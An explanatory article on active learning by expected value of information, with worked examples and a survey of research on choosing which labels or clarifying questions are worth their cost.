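# Active learning by expected value of information: choosing the labels most worth asking for

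## What is the expected value of information, and why would a learner need it?

Active learning is a form of machine learning in which the learner chooses which examples a person will label. Ordinary supervised training starts with examples that people have already labeled, such as customer messages sorted into complaints and everything else. Gathering the messages costs almost nothing, but labeling them is expensive because somebody has to read each one. A firm may well have a million messages and only enough money to label five hundred, so it has to choose which five hundred to label.

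The unlabelled examples are called the pool, and each request for a person to label one is a query. The learner ranks candidate queries by a score called its selection rule, or often its "acquisition function". It usually trains on a few labels, scores the pool, sends the best candidates to a person, retrains on the answers, and repeats until the labelling budget runs out. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) states the premise of this approach, which is that an algorithm can perform well with few training examples if they are the right ones.

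Most selection rules are designed to make the model more accurate, but a model is usually a means to something else. The text classifier in the same paper is used only to estimate which values people put first, so the selection rule favours texts that would help that estimate. The expected value of information (EVOI) generalises this idea. It scores a query by how much the answer would improve the learner's later decision, on average.

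### Beliefs, utilities and answers

The calculation needs a list of the learner's possible actions and a utility for each, which is a number for how good the result would be. Utilities depend on facts the learner does not know, so it also needs a probability for each hypothesis about those facts. Its probabilities after the answers seen so far are called its posterior. When a new answer arrives, the learner updates the posterior using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each hypothesis by the probability of that answer under the hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

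That second factor comes from a response model, the assumed probability of each answer given what the person wants. People misread questions and change their minds, and a learner that took every answer as gospel would draw conclusions that are too strong. For queries that ask which of two options is better, a common choice is the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(A) for the reward of option A, which is how much the person values it. The chance that the person prefers A to B is then

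$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

In this model, a person's chance of choosing the better of two options depends only on the difference in reward between them. If the rewards are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen. The better option's chance rises to 73% with a difference of one unit, 88% with two and 95% with three. People therefore make mistakes often when the rewards are close and rarely when they are far apart.

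Suppose a learner assigns equal probability to two hypotheses: a user values A two units above B, or one unit below it. The user picks A. That answer had a probability of 0.88 under the first hypothesis and 0.27 under the second, so the learner's probability for the first rises from 50% to 77%.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies the model to a robot that shows a person two possible movements and asks which is better. The paper also points out that the standard model simplifies the person's answer by making it depend only on reward, not on what the person happens to notice. The paper's version adds weights for how strongly each feature of the movements affects the answer.

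### The definition

The EVOI of a query is the expected utility of the best decision after the answer, minus the expected utility of the best decision now:

$$\mathrm{EVOI} = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}[u(a)\mid y]\Big] \;-\; \max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}[u(a)]$$

Here y stands for an answer, a for an action and u(a) for the action's utility. To compute the first term, the learner works out the posterior that each possible answer would produce and finds the expected utility of the best action under that posterior. It then averages these utilities, weighting each by the probability it currently assigns to the answer. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, called this "preposterior" analysis because it uses posteriors that the learner does not have yet.

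An answer that reveals the truth for certain gives perfect information. A less reliable answer gives imperfect information, which Raiffa and Schlaifer called sample information because their usual case was a sample from a batch of goods. No query about an unknown can be worth more than perfect information about it. This upper limit is often easy to compute, and Raiffa and Schlaifer used it to rule out at once any sampling programme that would cost more.

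### Ordering a meal

An assistant has to order either satay or curry for a user's dinner. Satay contains nuts, so it is worth −100 if the user has a nut allergy and 10 otherwise. Curry is safe and worth 8 either way. The assistant puts the chance of an allergy at 5%.

If the assistant doesn't ask, ordering satay has an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. Curry gives 8, so the assistant orders curry and misses the better dish in the 95% of cases where satay would have been harmless.

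Now suppose the assistant can ask about allergies and the reply is completely reliable. With probability 0.95, the user reports no allergy and the assistant orders satay, which has a value of 10. With probability 0.05, the user reports an allergy and it orders curry, which has a value of 8. The expected value is 9.9, compared with 8 without asking, so the question is worth 9.9 − 8 = 1.9.

Suppose instead that the reply is right only 90% of the time, whichever way the truth lies. The user may have misheard, or may not know what satay contains. The assistant hears "no allergy" with probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. After that reply the chance of an allergy is 0.005/0.86, or about 0.6%, and satay has an expected utility of 9.36. After the other reply, which comes with probability 0.14, the chance of an allergy is 32% and curry is plainly best. The expected result is 0.86 × 9.36 + 0.14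 × 8 = 9.17, which makes the question worth 1.17. Less reliable replies are worth less:

| How often the reply is right | Chance of an allergy after "no allergy" | Dish ordered after "no allergy" | Expected result | EVOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | satay | 9.90 | 1.90 |
| 90% | 0.6% | satay | 9.17 | 1.17 |
| 80% | 1.3% | satay | 8.44 | 0.44 |
| 70% | 2.2% | curry | 8.00 | 0 |

In the last row, a reply that is right 70% of the time still carries information, because a reassuring reply more than halves the chance of an allergy. But satay is the better order only when that chance is below about 1.8%, and the reply cannot bring it that low. The assistant would order curry whatever the reply, so it gains nothing by asking.

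The question's value also depends on the starting probability of an allergy. With reliable replies, the question is worth most, about 1.96, when that probability is 1.8% and the two dishes have equal expected value. At 50%, it is worth only 1.0, because half the time the assistant would learn that it should order the curry, which it was going to do anyway.

### Why the value is never negative

Before subtracting the cost of asking, the EVOI of a query is never negative for a learner that updates by Bayes' rule and then takes the best action. Such a learner could ignore the answer and take the action it would have taken without it, which has the same expected utility as deciding now. Choosing the best action after each answer does at least as well.

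Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives the proof in a form that takes one line. Let g(y, a) be the probability of answer y times the expected utility of action a once y is known. Deciding after the answer and deciding before it then differ only in the order of two operations:

$$\sum_{y}\max_{a} g(y,a) \;\ge\; \max_{a}\sum_{y} g(y,a)$$

On the left side, the learner can choose a different action for each answer, while on the right it must choose one action for all of them. The two sides are equal when a single action is best, or tied for best, after every possible answer. The query is then worth nothing, because no answer would give the learner a reason to change its action.

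The guarantee holds on average, so a true answer can still lead to a worse result in a particular case. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) gives the example of a person who thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 in any weather. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so the person plans to stay in. Then they learn that it is not raining, which raises the average for going out to 10. They go out, but it is windy, and they get 6 instead of the 8 they would have got by staying in. Averaged over all three kinds of weather, though, finding out whether it is raining raises the expected result from 8 to about 9.3.

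The proof also assumes conditions that may fail in a real exchange. One is that asking doesn't change the facts. Skyrms illustrates this with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to check. Another is that the learner interprets what it hears correctly. In an example from Pettigrew, four equally likely states are numbered 1 to 4 and arranged in a ring. The learner hears only that the truth is one of three neighbouring states, and the true one is always in the middle. If the learner ignores how the statement was chosen, it will think that the true number is probably even when it is odd, and odd when it is even. Offered a bet on odd or even that pays 4 for a win and costs 6 for a loss, it will take the wrong side every time, whereas it would have declined both bets if it had heard nothing.

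Similarly, if the dinner assistant believes replies are perfectly reliable when they are right only 70% of the time, it will order satay after every "no allergy". Its true expected result is then 7.71, which is worse than never asking. The guarantee that information cannot hurt holds under the learner's own probabilities, so it means little unless those are roughly accurate.

### Facts that matter and facts that do not

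In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether four leading language models favour questions whose answers could change their plans. They used 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning staff. The model receives a request and some incomplete records, and an operator reveals the missing facts only in reply to specific questions. An optimisation program works out which of those facts alter the best plan.

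In one task, an agent must blend candy using records that give outdated prices for glucose syrup and maltose. The change in the price of syrup lowers the best possible profit from 3,250 dollars to 2,800, but the same blend is best at either price, so asking for the current syrup price doesn't help the agent. Asking about maltose is useful because correcting its price changes the best blend.

Tang and colleagues measure the loss that the safest plan could still suffer if the agent never found out whether a fact holds. This is not strictly EVOI, because it uses no probabilities, but it is also zero when one plan is best either way. They paired facts that change the plan with similar-looking facts that do not, and the models uncovered 39–52% of the first kind and 32–41% of the second. On a scale where 0 is an optimal plan and 1 an unworkable one, the best model's first plan had a loss of 0.03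 when it received every fact at the outset and 0.60 when it had to ask. The operator in these runs was itself a language model, calibrated on 79 sessions with human participants, so the exact figures might differ with real people. Still, the gap between 0.03 and 0.60 is hard to attribute to poor planning, since these models could plan but mostly failed to ask for the facts their plans depended on.

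A fact's value also depends on what the agent already knows. In a task about door-to-door rides, knowing the 25-minute limit on each ride makes no difference to an agent that has only the records, but a noticeable one (0.141 on the same scale) to an agent that knows all the other missing facts. Between the same two agents, the value of knowing about one vehicle's early return falls from 0.353 to 0.007. A learner therefore cannot rank its queries once and work down the list, because each answer changes the value of the remaining questions.

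### Subtracting the cost of asking

Questions take up people's time, so a learner should ask only when the net gain is positive. Raiffa and Schlaifer defined the net gain of an experiment as the expected value of its information minus the expected cost of obtaining it. In the dinner example, if the cost of interrupting the user is 1.5, asking is worthwhile when the reply is perfectly reliable, with a net gain of 0.4, but not when it is 90% reliable.

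The subtraction makes sense only if both quantities are in the same unit, and Raiffa and Schlaifer discussed how to choose one. The director of a clinic who is testing a new drug can count the benefit in patients cured later and the loss in patients who go uncured during the trial. For a scientist measuring a physical constant, they suggested an exchange rate between further observations and reductions in squared error. Both approaches require a judgement from the person concerned. An assistant also needs such a judgement to decide how many points of dinner quality a moment of the user's attention is worth.

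For language-model assistants, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, weigh the expected gain from a question against the mental effort it demands of the user. The common alternative is to ask whenever confidence falls below a fixed threshold, but they object that such thresholds need retuning for every task. A threshold that suits a casual game will not suit a medical diagnosis, where being wrong matters far more.

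*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that asks a question only if the value of asking, minus a penalty for asking, exceeds the value of acting at once. (In the paper, "value of information" means the total expected reward after the answer rather than the gain over acting at once, but this leads to the same choice.) In a household planning test, the assistant satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, while a model specially trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The users were simulated, so the test did not capture boredom or annoyance at being questioned. In a variant of a question-answering test where the user could easily correct a wrong answer, the assistant often chose to answer without asking and wait for any correction. That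 is reasonable when a mistake would do little harm, as with the choice of a side dish, but not when it could be dangerous, as with nuts and a possible allergy.

### Origins

Philosophers usually credit I. J. Good with the theorem that free information never has negative expected value, which he proved in a three-page note in 1967. Good was replying to A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability that takes in more of the evidence, if each probability is correct relative to the evidence behind it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea further back. Leonard Savage proved a version in 1954, and Frank Ramsey had sketched one in a note that he never published. Hosiasson, a logician from Warsaw, published a closely related argument about repeated bets in 1931, but few people noticed it.

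The quantities used to measure the value of information came from business schools and engineering. Raiffa and Schlaifer, at Harvard, wrote for people who had to decide whether to accept a shipment of parts or how large a sample to draw, and they gave separate names to the value of perfect information, the value of sample information and the net gain. Ronald Howard's "Information Value Theory" (1966) analyzes how much a contractor preparing a sealed bid should pay a clairvoyant to reveal the lowest rival offer.

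*On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956) had already proposed a different measure of information, based on Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Shannon measured uncertainty by entropy, which is larger the more evenly the probabilities are spread over the possibilities. Lindley's measure, expected information gain, is the expected fall in entropy once the answer is known, regardless of how the knowledge will be used. He meant it for experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Many recent systems use it to choose questions for assistants that do have decisions to make, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that a question can score highly on this measure and still have no bearing on the task.

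## How does a learner compute what a label is worth?

The dinner assistant had one possible question and two dishes to choose from. A learner that sorts customer messages faces the same calculation on a much larger scale. It can ask for the label of any unlabelled message in the pool, and its decisions are its predictions for all the messages in that pool. A label is worth asking for when it improves enough of those predictions to justify its cost.

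### The procedure

Write L for the learner's current expected loss. For each example in the pool, the learner picks the prediction with the lowest expected cost, and L is the sum of those costs. To choose a query, the learner then works through these steps:

1. Take one candidate x from the pool and suppose that it has a particular label y.
2. Update the model as if a person had just given that label.
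3. Find the best prediction for every example under the updated model, and add up the expected losses. Call the total L(x, y).
4. Do the same for every other label x could have, and average the totals, weighting each by the current probability of that label.
5. Subtract this average from L, then subtract c(x), the cost of labelling x.
6. Repeat for every candidate and ask about the one with the highest result. If no result is above zero, stop asking.

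In symbols, the net value of asking about x is

$$V(x) = L - \sum_{y} P(y\mid x)\,L(x,y) - c(x)$$

The first two terms together are the EVOI of the label, with losses in place of utilities.

Suppose the pool contains 30 messages about a new invoice layout, all so alike that a label for one is strong evidence about the rest. The learner assigns each a 40% chance of being a complaint. Sorting a message wrongly costs 1 dollar, and paying someone to label one costs 50 cents. With no label, the learner treats all 30 as ordinary messages, for an expected loss of 30 × 0.4 = 12 dollars.

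If a person labels one of them a complaint, the probability for the other 29 rises to 90%. The learner treats them as complaints, with an expected loss of 29 × 0.1 = 2.90 dollars. If the label is "not a complaint", the probability falls to 6.7% and the expected loss is 1.93 dollars. The average loss, weighted by the probability of each label, is 0.4 × 2.90 + 0.6 × 1.93 = 2.32 dollars, so the label is worth 12 − 2.32 = 9.68 dollars, or 9.18 after paying the reader.

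If a message also has a 40% chance of being a complaint but resembles nothing else in the pool, a label for it removes only its own expected loss of 40 cents. The label costs 50 cents, so the learner should not ask for it.

### Expected error reduction

*Toward Optimal Active Learning through Sampling Estimation of Error Reduction* (Roy and McCallum, 2001) applied this calculation to text classification. Cohn and colleagues had shown in 1996 how to pick the example that most reduces future error, but only for two simple regression models in which a formula gives the answer directly. Text classifiers have no such formula, so Roy and McCallum's method adds each candidate to the training set with each possible label, retrains, and estimates the error that would remain. This method is known as expected error reduction. It leaves out the cost of labelling, which doesn't affect the ranking of candidates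 if every document takes equally long to read.

The learner cannot count its errors on unlabelled documents, so it estimates them from its own probabilities. Roy and McCallum tried two loss functions. Under 0/1 loss, every mistake counts as one, and the expected loss on a document is one minus the probability of its most likely class. Log loss is larger the less probability the learner gave to the true class. The learner's estimate of its log loss on a document is the entropy of its class probabilities for that document.

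These estimates are only as accurate as the probabilities used to compute them. Roy and McCallum used naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each word as independent evidence. Because words in real documents are related, the classifier counts similar evidence several times and produces probabilities too close to 0 or 1. To make these less extreme, Roy and McCallum drew three random resamples of the labelled documents, trained a classifier on each, and averaged the classifiers' probabilities.

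One experiment tested the method on separating posts from two internet newsgroups, one about computer graphics and the other about a windowing system. The learner started with six labels and chose further queries from a training pool of 1,000 posts, with another 1,000 held back for testing. Averaged over ten trials, it reached 77.2% accuracy after 16 queries, compared with 89.2% when the whole pool was labelled. The next-best method needed 68 queries to reach the same accuracy as the learner did after 16. It was a form of query by committee, which trains several models and asks about documents on which they disagree, here with a preference for documents similar to many others. On a harder pair of newsgroups, the gap was smaller, with the learner needing 42 queries and the committee 70. For sorting engineering job adverts, the learner reached 82% accuracy after 5 queries, while both random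 choice and the committee needed 36.

The method's early queries in the graphics experiment also looked sensible. On average, 9.8 of the first ten documents it chose were tutorials or lists of frequently asked questions, which cover much of a newsgroup's vocabulary, compared with 5.8 for the committee method.

All these results used log loss. With 0/1 loss, the method did no better than random choice, and Roy and McCallum had no explanation. One possible explanation is that, under 0/1 loss, a label has value only if it might change the most likely class of some document. If few single labels can do that, most candidates have a value near zero and the choice among them is arbitrary. Under log loss, a label also has value if it is expected to sharpen the probabilities, even when the predicted classes stay the same. Log loss can therefore be the better guide when the learner looks only one query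 ahead, even though 0/1 loss measures the classification decision more directly.

### Mistakes and labels in one currency

Kapoor, Horvitz and Basu (2007), in *Selective Supervision*, added the costs. Their learner sorts examples into two classes, +1 and −1, and a risk matrix sets the price of each kind of mistake:

| True class | Classified as +1 | Classified as −1 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | R₁₂ |
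| −1 | R₂₁ | 0 |

Let pᵢ be the classifier's probability that example i belongs to class +1. Labelled examples still carry some risk, because the classifier may get them wrong even after training on them. Their total risk is

$$J_L = \sum_{i\in L^+} R_{12}(1-p_i) + \sum_{i\in L^-} R_{21}\,p_i$$

where L⁺ and L⁻ are the examples labelled +1 and −1. For unlabelled examples the true class is unknown, so Kapoor and colleagues let the classifier's probability stand in for the true one:

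$$J_U \approx \sum_{i\in U} (R_{12}+R_{21})\,p_i(1-p_i)$$

The total cost is the total risk, J_L + J_U, plus the price of every label bought so far. For each candidate j, the learner computes the total risk if the label is +1 and if it is −1, then averages the two with weights p_j and 1 − p_j. The value of asking for the label, which Kapoor and colleagues call the value of information, is the expected fall in risk minus the labelling cost C_j. If the price of a label depends on its class, the learner uses the expected price.

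When risks and labelling costs are in the same currency, the learner also has a stopping rule. It stops asking for labels once the best candidate has a negative net value, because no single label is then worth its cost. This calculation assumes that the classifier will handle only the examples already in hand. If it will also sort new messages for years, each label has more chances to repay its cost, and the calculation needs a forecast of how often people will use the classifier.

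Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the effect of costs with two interlocking half-moons of points, one for each class, and a few labels in each. When every mistake and every label costs 1, the points nearest the boundary between the classes have the highest value. When misclassifying a −1 costs ten times as much as misclassifying a +1, the highest-value points are still near the boundary but probably belong to class −1. When the mistakes cost the same but a label costs 1.25 for a −1 and 1 for a +1, the highest-value points are on the probable +1 side, where labels are likely to cost less.

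The formula for unlabelled points gives the expected loss from guessing +1 with probability pᵢ, whereas the exact calculation above assumes that the learner always makes the prediction with the lower expected loss. With R₁₂ = 1 and R₂₁ = 10, that prediction is −1 until pᵢ passes 10/11, where the expected loss is greatest, at about 0.91. The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) in the formula is greatest at pᵢ = 0.5, whatever the values of R₁₂ and R₂₁. In Kapoor and colleagues' version, the difference between R₁₂ and R₂₁ therefore affects the choice only through the risk on labelled points. A user for whom these values are very unequal would do better to compute the lower expected loss directly.

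Their main experiment used 207 voicemail messages that one person had received over eight months. The classifier had to tell whether the caller was personally close to the recipient, whether the call came from a mobile phone, and whether the message was urgent. It worked from features such as pitch, pauses, message length and time of day. Since someone has to listen to a message to label it, labelling cost 1 cent per second of audio. Every misclassification cost 10 dollars. Each run began with one labelled message per class and added 20 queries, and the results are averages over 20 runs:

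| Task | Accuracy, value-based choice | Accuracy, random choice | Total cost, value-based choice | Total cost, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close caller | 72.9% | 67.8% | $518.50 | $635.00 |
| Mobile phone | 66.9% | 63.0% | $632.20 | $727.60 |
| Urgent | 53.2% | 53.2% | $899.50 | $913.00 |

The value-based rule cut the total cost by 18% for close callers and 13% for mobile phones. It made no significant difference for urgency. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this to features that poorly separate urgent messages from the rest. Choosing labels carefully helps little when no label would improve the classifier much.

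Kapoor and colleagues also compared the rule with two others. One selects the message whose class is least certain, and the other selects the message expected to change the classifier's posterior most, measured by entropy. They plot all four rules for the close-caller and mobile tasks and report significant gains over the other methods in both accuracy and cost, but give exact figures only for the comparison with random choice. The data came from a single mailbox, and labelling was cheap relative to errors: a one-minute message cost 60 cents to label and 10 dollars to misclassify. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the ranking of candidates than for the stopping rule, which would matter more if labels were expensive.

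### The computing burden

The procedure requires a model update for each possible label of each candidate. With 1,000 candidates and two classes, the learner must train 2,000 models to choose a single query. If it scores the whole pool with each model, it makes two million predictions. The learner repeats this computation after each answer to choose the next query.

Several shortcuts make this computation practical. For naive Bayes, adding a document only changes some word counts, so Roy and McCallum updated the counts instead of retraining, and adjusted predictions only for documents that shared words with the candidate. In the newsgroup experiments they considered 250 random candidates per round, and they suggest that a few hundred documents are enough to estimate the remaining error. Most queries then took under a second to choose, while a person needs 30 seconds or more to label a document.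 They conclude that using more computation to save a query is nearly always worthwhile.

Kapoor and colleagues used a Gaussian process classifier, which keeps a posterior over possible classifiers and so yields probabilities directly. Standard fitting takes time proportional to the cube of the number of labels, and they would have had to run it twice per candidate. Instead, they multiplied the current posterior by the one new piece of evidence and fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the product. This is less accurate than a full refit but avoids the cubic-time computation for each candidate.

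For larger models, a learner can also avoid retraining by using an influence function, which estimates from the gradients of the loss at the current parameters how far one extra labelled example would move the model and how that move would change its loss on other examples. Lejeune Herman, Suykens and Goos (2026), in *Budgeted Subset Selection with a Transferable Learned Value Model*, prove that this estimate gives every candidate an expected gain of exactly zero if the possible labels are weighted by the classifier's own probabilities.

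For example, suppose a classifier gives a message a 70% chance of being a complaint. The label "complaint" would move the model by an amount proportional to 0.3, the gap between its prediction and the truth, and "not a complaint" would move it the other way by an amount proportional to 0.7. Weighted by the classifier's own probabilities, the two moves cancel, since 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.3 × 0.7. If the true chance of a complaint were 90%, the expected move would be proportional to 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.2. So on this estimate a label has an expected effect only where the classifier's probabilities are wrong, and the classifier can't be used to find where that is.

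The result applies to linear approximations of a classifier trained on log loss. Roy and McCallum's scores are not all zero because full retraining also captures the curvature that a linear approximation leaves out. But the result does mean that the gradient method that requires the least computation needs information from outside the current classifier.

### Learning the value from other tasks

Lejeune Herman and colleagues estimate a label's worth using tasks whose labels are already known, where they can compute how much each label would have helped. They then train a separate value model to predict this gain from facts available before anyone labels the example. On a new task, the learner runs the value model once per candidate, without any retraining. Others had tried learned value models since 2017, but on much smaller problems.

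For images, the value model is a small neural network with seven inputs. Three measure the classifier's uncertainty about the image. Two measure the image's distance from the nearest labelled image and how densely other images surround it. The last two are the share of the pool already labelled and the number of querying rounds so far. The value model can therefore learn that typical images help most at the start and uncertain ones later. The full method, SALVES, also keeps the images in each batch (a set of queries sent out together) different from one another.

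The main test, from November 2026, used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A fixed pretrained network turned each photograph into a list of features, and a simple classifier learned from the features of the labelled photographs. With 100 photographs per class in the pool and between two and ten labels per class, SALVES averaged 64.9% accuracy over 20 runs. The best competing rule, TypiClust, which picks typical images from different clusters, averaged 63.1%. Choosing images at random averaged 58.8%, and choosing the image with the highest entropy averaged 53.6%.

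With a pool of about 640,000 photographs, SALVES matched or beat the best competing method up to 50 labels per class. It was 0.17 points behind at 100 labels per class and level from 200 onward. Above 50 labels per class, SALVES switches to a plain uncertainty rule, which largely explains why the results there are so close.

The learned values also carried over to new data. A value model trained on half of the ImageNet classes beat TypiClust by 1.76 points on the other half, about as much as one trained directly on those classes. When Lejeune Herman and colleagues replaced the pretrained network with each of six others, the lead ranged from 1.17 to 2.16 points. On pairs of handwritten digits, the average lead over the best rival was 0.46 points, and much of it came from distinguishing 4s from 9s. A value model trained on digits and then applied to pictures of clothing was statistically tied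 with TypiClust.

This approach needs a stock of solved tasks that resemble the new one. Lejeune Herman and colleagues rescale the gains within each round before training, so the predictions rank the candidates but no longer estimate how much each label is worth, as the original calculation did. The learner can therefore choose which label to request next, but it cannot compare the gain with the cost of asking and must stop when a fixed budget runs out. Some of the accuracy also comes from keeping each batch varied, so the lead over other rules is not due to the value model alone.

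### Two coins

Every method so far is a one-step rule, which values each query as if the learner had to act right after the answer. Such rules can fail badly when answers are useful only together.

Suppose somebody tosses two fair coins out of sight and offers the learner a bet. Accepting pays 1 if the coins match and −1 if they don't, and refusing pays 0. Accepting without seeing either coin has an expected payoff of 0, the same as refusing. The learner can pay 0.1 to look at either coin.

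Seeing either coin alone leaves the chance of a match at 50%, whether it shows heads or tails. The expected payoff doesn't change, so asking about either coin has an EVOI of 0 and a net value of −0.1. A one-step rule therefore stops before asking anything.

A learner that looks at both coins accepts when they match and refuses otherwise. Its expected payoff is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, or 0.3 after subtracting 0.2 for the two looks. After the first look, the second coin's expected value of information (EVOI) rises from 0 to 0.5.

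Considering pairs of queries solves this case but not the general problem. Suppose the bet pays 1 when the number of heads among ten coins is even and −1 when it is odd. Seeing nine coins is worth nothing, and then seeing the tenth is worth 0.5, so a learner would have to plan all ten looks to find any value in the first. Planning every sequence soon becomes impossible, because the number of sequences multiplies with each step. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their stopping rule has this problem, since it may end the labelling while a group of labels could still lower the total cost.

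Like the coins, two medical test results can mean little separately but settle the treatment together. Greedily picking the query with the highest value of information can then be far more expensive than the best plan. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) constructs problems in which it costs at least on the order of n/log n times as much, where n is the number of hypotheses. Going from a thousand hypotheses to a million makes that factor about 500 times larger.

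### What greedy querying can still guarantee

Greedy choice works well when queries have diminishing returns. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, gave this idea a precise form for learners that see each answer before choosing the next query. Let Δ(q | A) be the expected benefit of query q after the answers A. The benefit is adaptive submodular if

$$\Delta(q\mid A) \ge \Delta(q\mid A') \quad \text{whenever } A' \text{ contains } A$$

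If further answers never make a query more useful, and no query has a negative expected benefit, a greedy learner with a fixed number of queries gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the expected benefit of the best possible plan with the same number. The first condition also saves computing, because it makes a candidate's score from an earlier round an upper limit on its score now. The learner can skip any candidate whose old score is below a current score it has already computed. In Golovin and Krause's sensor-placement tests, this made selection between 4 and 40 times faster.

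EVOI has no such property in general, as the second coin shows. The usual remedy is to choose queries greedily using a substitute score that does have it. Golovin, Krause and Ray's version, called EC², lists every pair of hypotheses that have different best decisions and weights each pair by the product of the two hypotheses' probabilities. An answer cuts a pair if it rules out at least one of the two hypotheses, and the learner picks the query with the highest expected weight cut per unit cost. Once it has cut every pair, all the remaining hypotheses have the same best decision.

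With the two coins there are four hypotheses, each with probability 1/4. The learner should accept the bet under heads-heads or tails-tails and refuse it under heads-tails or tails-heads. Four pairs of hypotheses therefore call for different decisions, and each pair has a weight of 1/16. If the first coin is heads, only the pair of heads-heads and heads-tails survives. The first look scores 3/16 for the pairs it eliminates, and the second scores 1/16, so the returns diminish and the learner has a reason to take the first look.

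A learner could also solve the coin problem by ruling out as many hypotheses as possible, regardless of the decision, but this strategy can waste queries on other problems. In another example from Golovin, Krause and Ray, each of n tests checks for one of n equally likely hypotheses, and the decision depends only on whether the last hypothesis is true. The test for that hypothesis is enough to make the decision, but a learner that counts eliminated hypotheses scores all the tests equally and may run about n/2 of them.

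The guarantee for EC² limits the expected cost of reaching a settled decision, but it relied on a general bound from Golovin and Krause whose proof was flawed. They replaced it with a weaker bound, which *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) showed to be false too. In its counterexample, the aim is to get one success from three low-cost tests and one high-cost test that always succeeds. The low-cost tests are equally likely to succeed at first, but one overlaps with both of the others. A greedy learner may start with that one, and its cost is then 15% higher than the best plan's, although the bound implied that it would be no higher. A computer search found a case with a 30% gap.

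The bound that now stands comes from Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022), in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*:

$$\text{greedy cost} \le 4\left(1+\ln\frac{Q}{\eta}\right)\times \text{lowest possible cost}$$

Here Q is the total score the learner must reach and η is the smallest shortfall that can remain before it gets there. For EC² with 100 equally likely hypotheses, the bound is a factor of about 41, compared with about 10 under the original bound. The learner is unlikely to do 41 times worse than the optimum in practice. The bound is useful because it grows slowly, reaching only about 115 for a million hypotheses, while the penalty for greedy EVOI can grow almost in proportion to n.

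EC² assumes that each hypothesis calls for exactly one decision, but often several would work. For example, a person who wants a horror film may be happy with any of fifty. *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (Javdani, Chen and colleagues, 2014) therefore gives each decision a region, the set of hypotheses under which it would succeed, and allows the regions to overlap. The learner can stop as soon as all the remaining hypotheses lie inside any one region. A robot that has to press a button doesn't need to find the button's exact position if one movement would work for every position still possible.

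Comparing hypotheses in pairs is not enough, because three hypotheses may share a good decision two at a time while no single decision suits all three. Javdani and colleagues' method cuts larger groups of hypotheses that no one decision covers, and they prove that greedy querying on this score is competitive with the best plan. The constants in their bound need the same correction as those for EC². The computation required grows exponentially with the size of the groups. *Submodular Surrogates for Value of Information* (Chen, Javdani and colleagues, 2015) avoids this growth by running a separate EC² calculation for each decision and combining the scores so that finishing any one calculation is enough. In most of the paper's tests, which included locating objects by touch with a robot arm and learning preferences from comparisons, this method clearly outperformed one-step value of information.

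All these guarantees concern the cost of reaching a decision as good, or nearly as good, as the one the learner would make if it had every answer. They do not cover the trade-off in Kapoor and colleagues' stopping rule, where a learner may rightly settle for a worse decision because finding a better one would cost too much. Unreliable answers add another difficulty, because the truth may still be uncertain after the learner has asked every question. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) offers another substitute score for that case.

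Noise can also hurt the one-step rule outside specially constructed examples. Golovin, Krause and Ray simulated people choosing between pairs of lotteries and tried to work out which of four economic theories described each person. Across 1,000 simulated cases with noisy choices, picking questions by one-step value of information identified the right theory significantly less often than picking them at random. Uncertainty sampling also did worse than random. Expected information gain did better than random, and a fast approximation to EC² did better still. When the theories' parameters were also uncertain, information gain did slightly better than the approximation.

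## How does it differ from asking about the most uncertain examples?

Computing an EVOI requires updating the model for each possible answer, but uncertainty sampling needs only the current model. It predicts a label for every example in the pool and selects the example with the least certain prediction for labeling. David Lewis and colleagues used this rule with text classifiers in the mid-1990s, and it is still a standard baseline for new selection rules.

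There are three common ways to measure how unsure a prediction is. Write p₁ for the probability of the likeliest class, p₂ for that of the next likeliest, and so on:

$$\text{least confidence}=1-p_1,\qquad \text{margin}=p_1-p_2,\qquad \text{entropy}=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

Least confidence is the chance that the model's best guess is wrong. The margin is how much more probable the best guess is than the runner-up, so the learner asks for labels where the margin is smallest. Entropy takes every class into account. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit.

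With two classes, all three scores put the examples in the same order, starting with those closest to 50–50. With more classes they can disagree. Take two messages that might each be a complaint, a question or a thank-you note:

| Message | Class probabilities | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, 25%, 25% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.50 bits |
| B | 48%, 47%, 5% | 0.52 | 0.01 | 1.24 bits |

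Entropy selects A, and either of the other scores selects B. But all three scores depend only on the current prediction for the candidate, while EVOI depends on how the label would change what the learner does.

### Labels that are mostly noise

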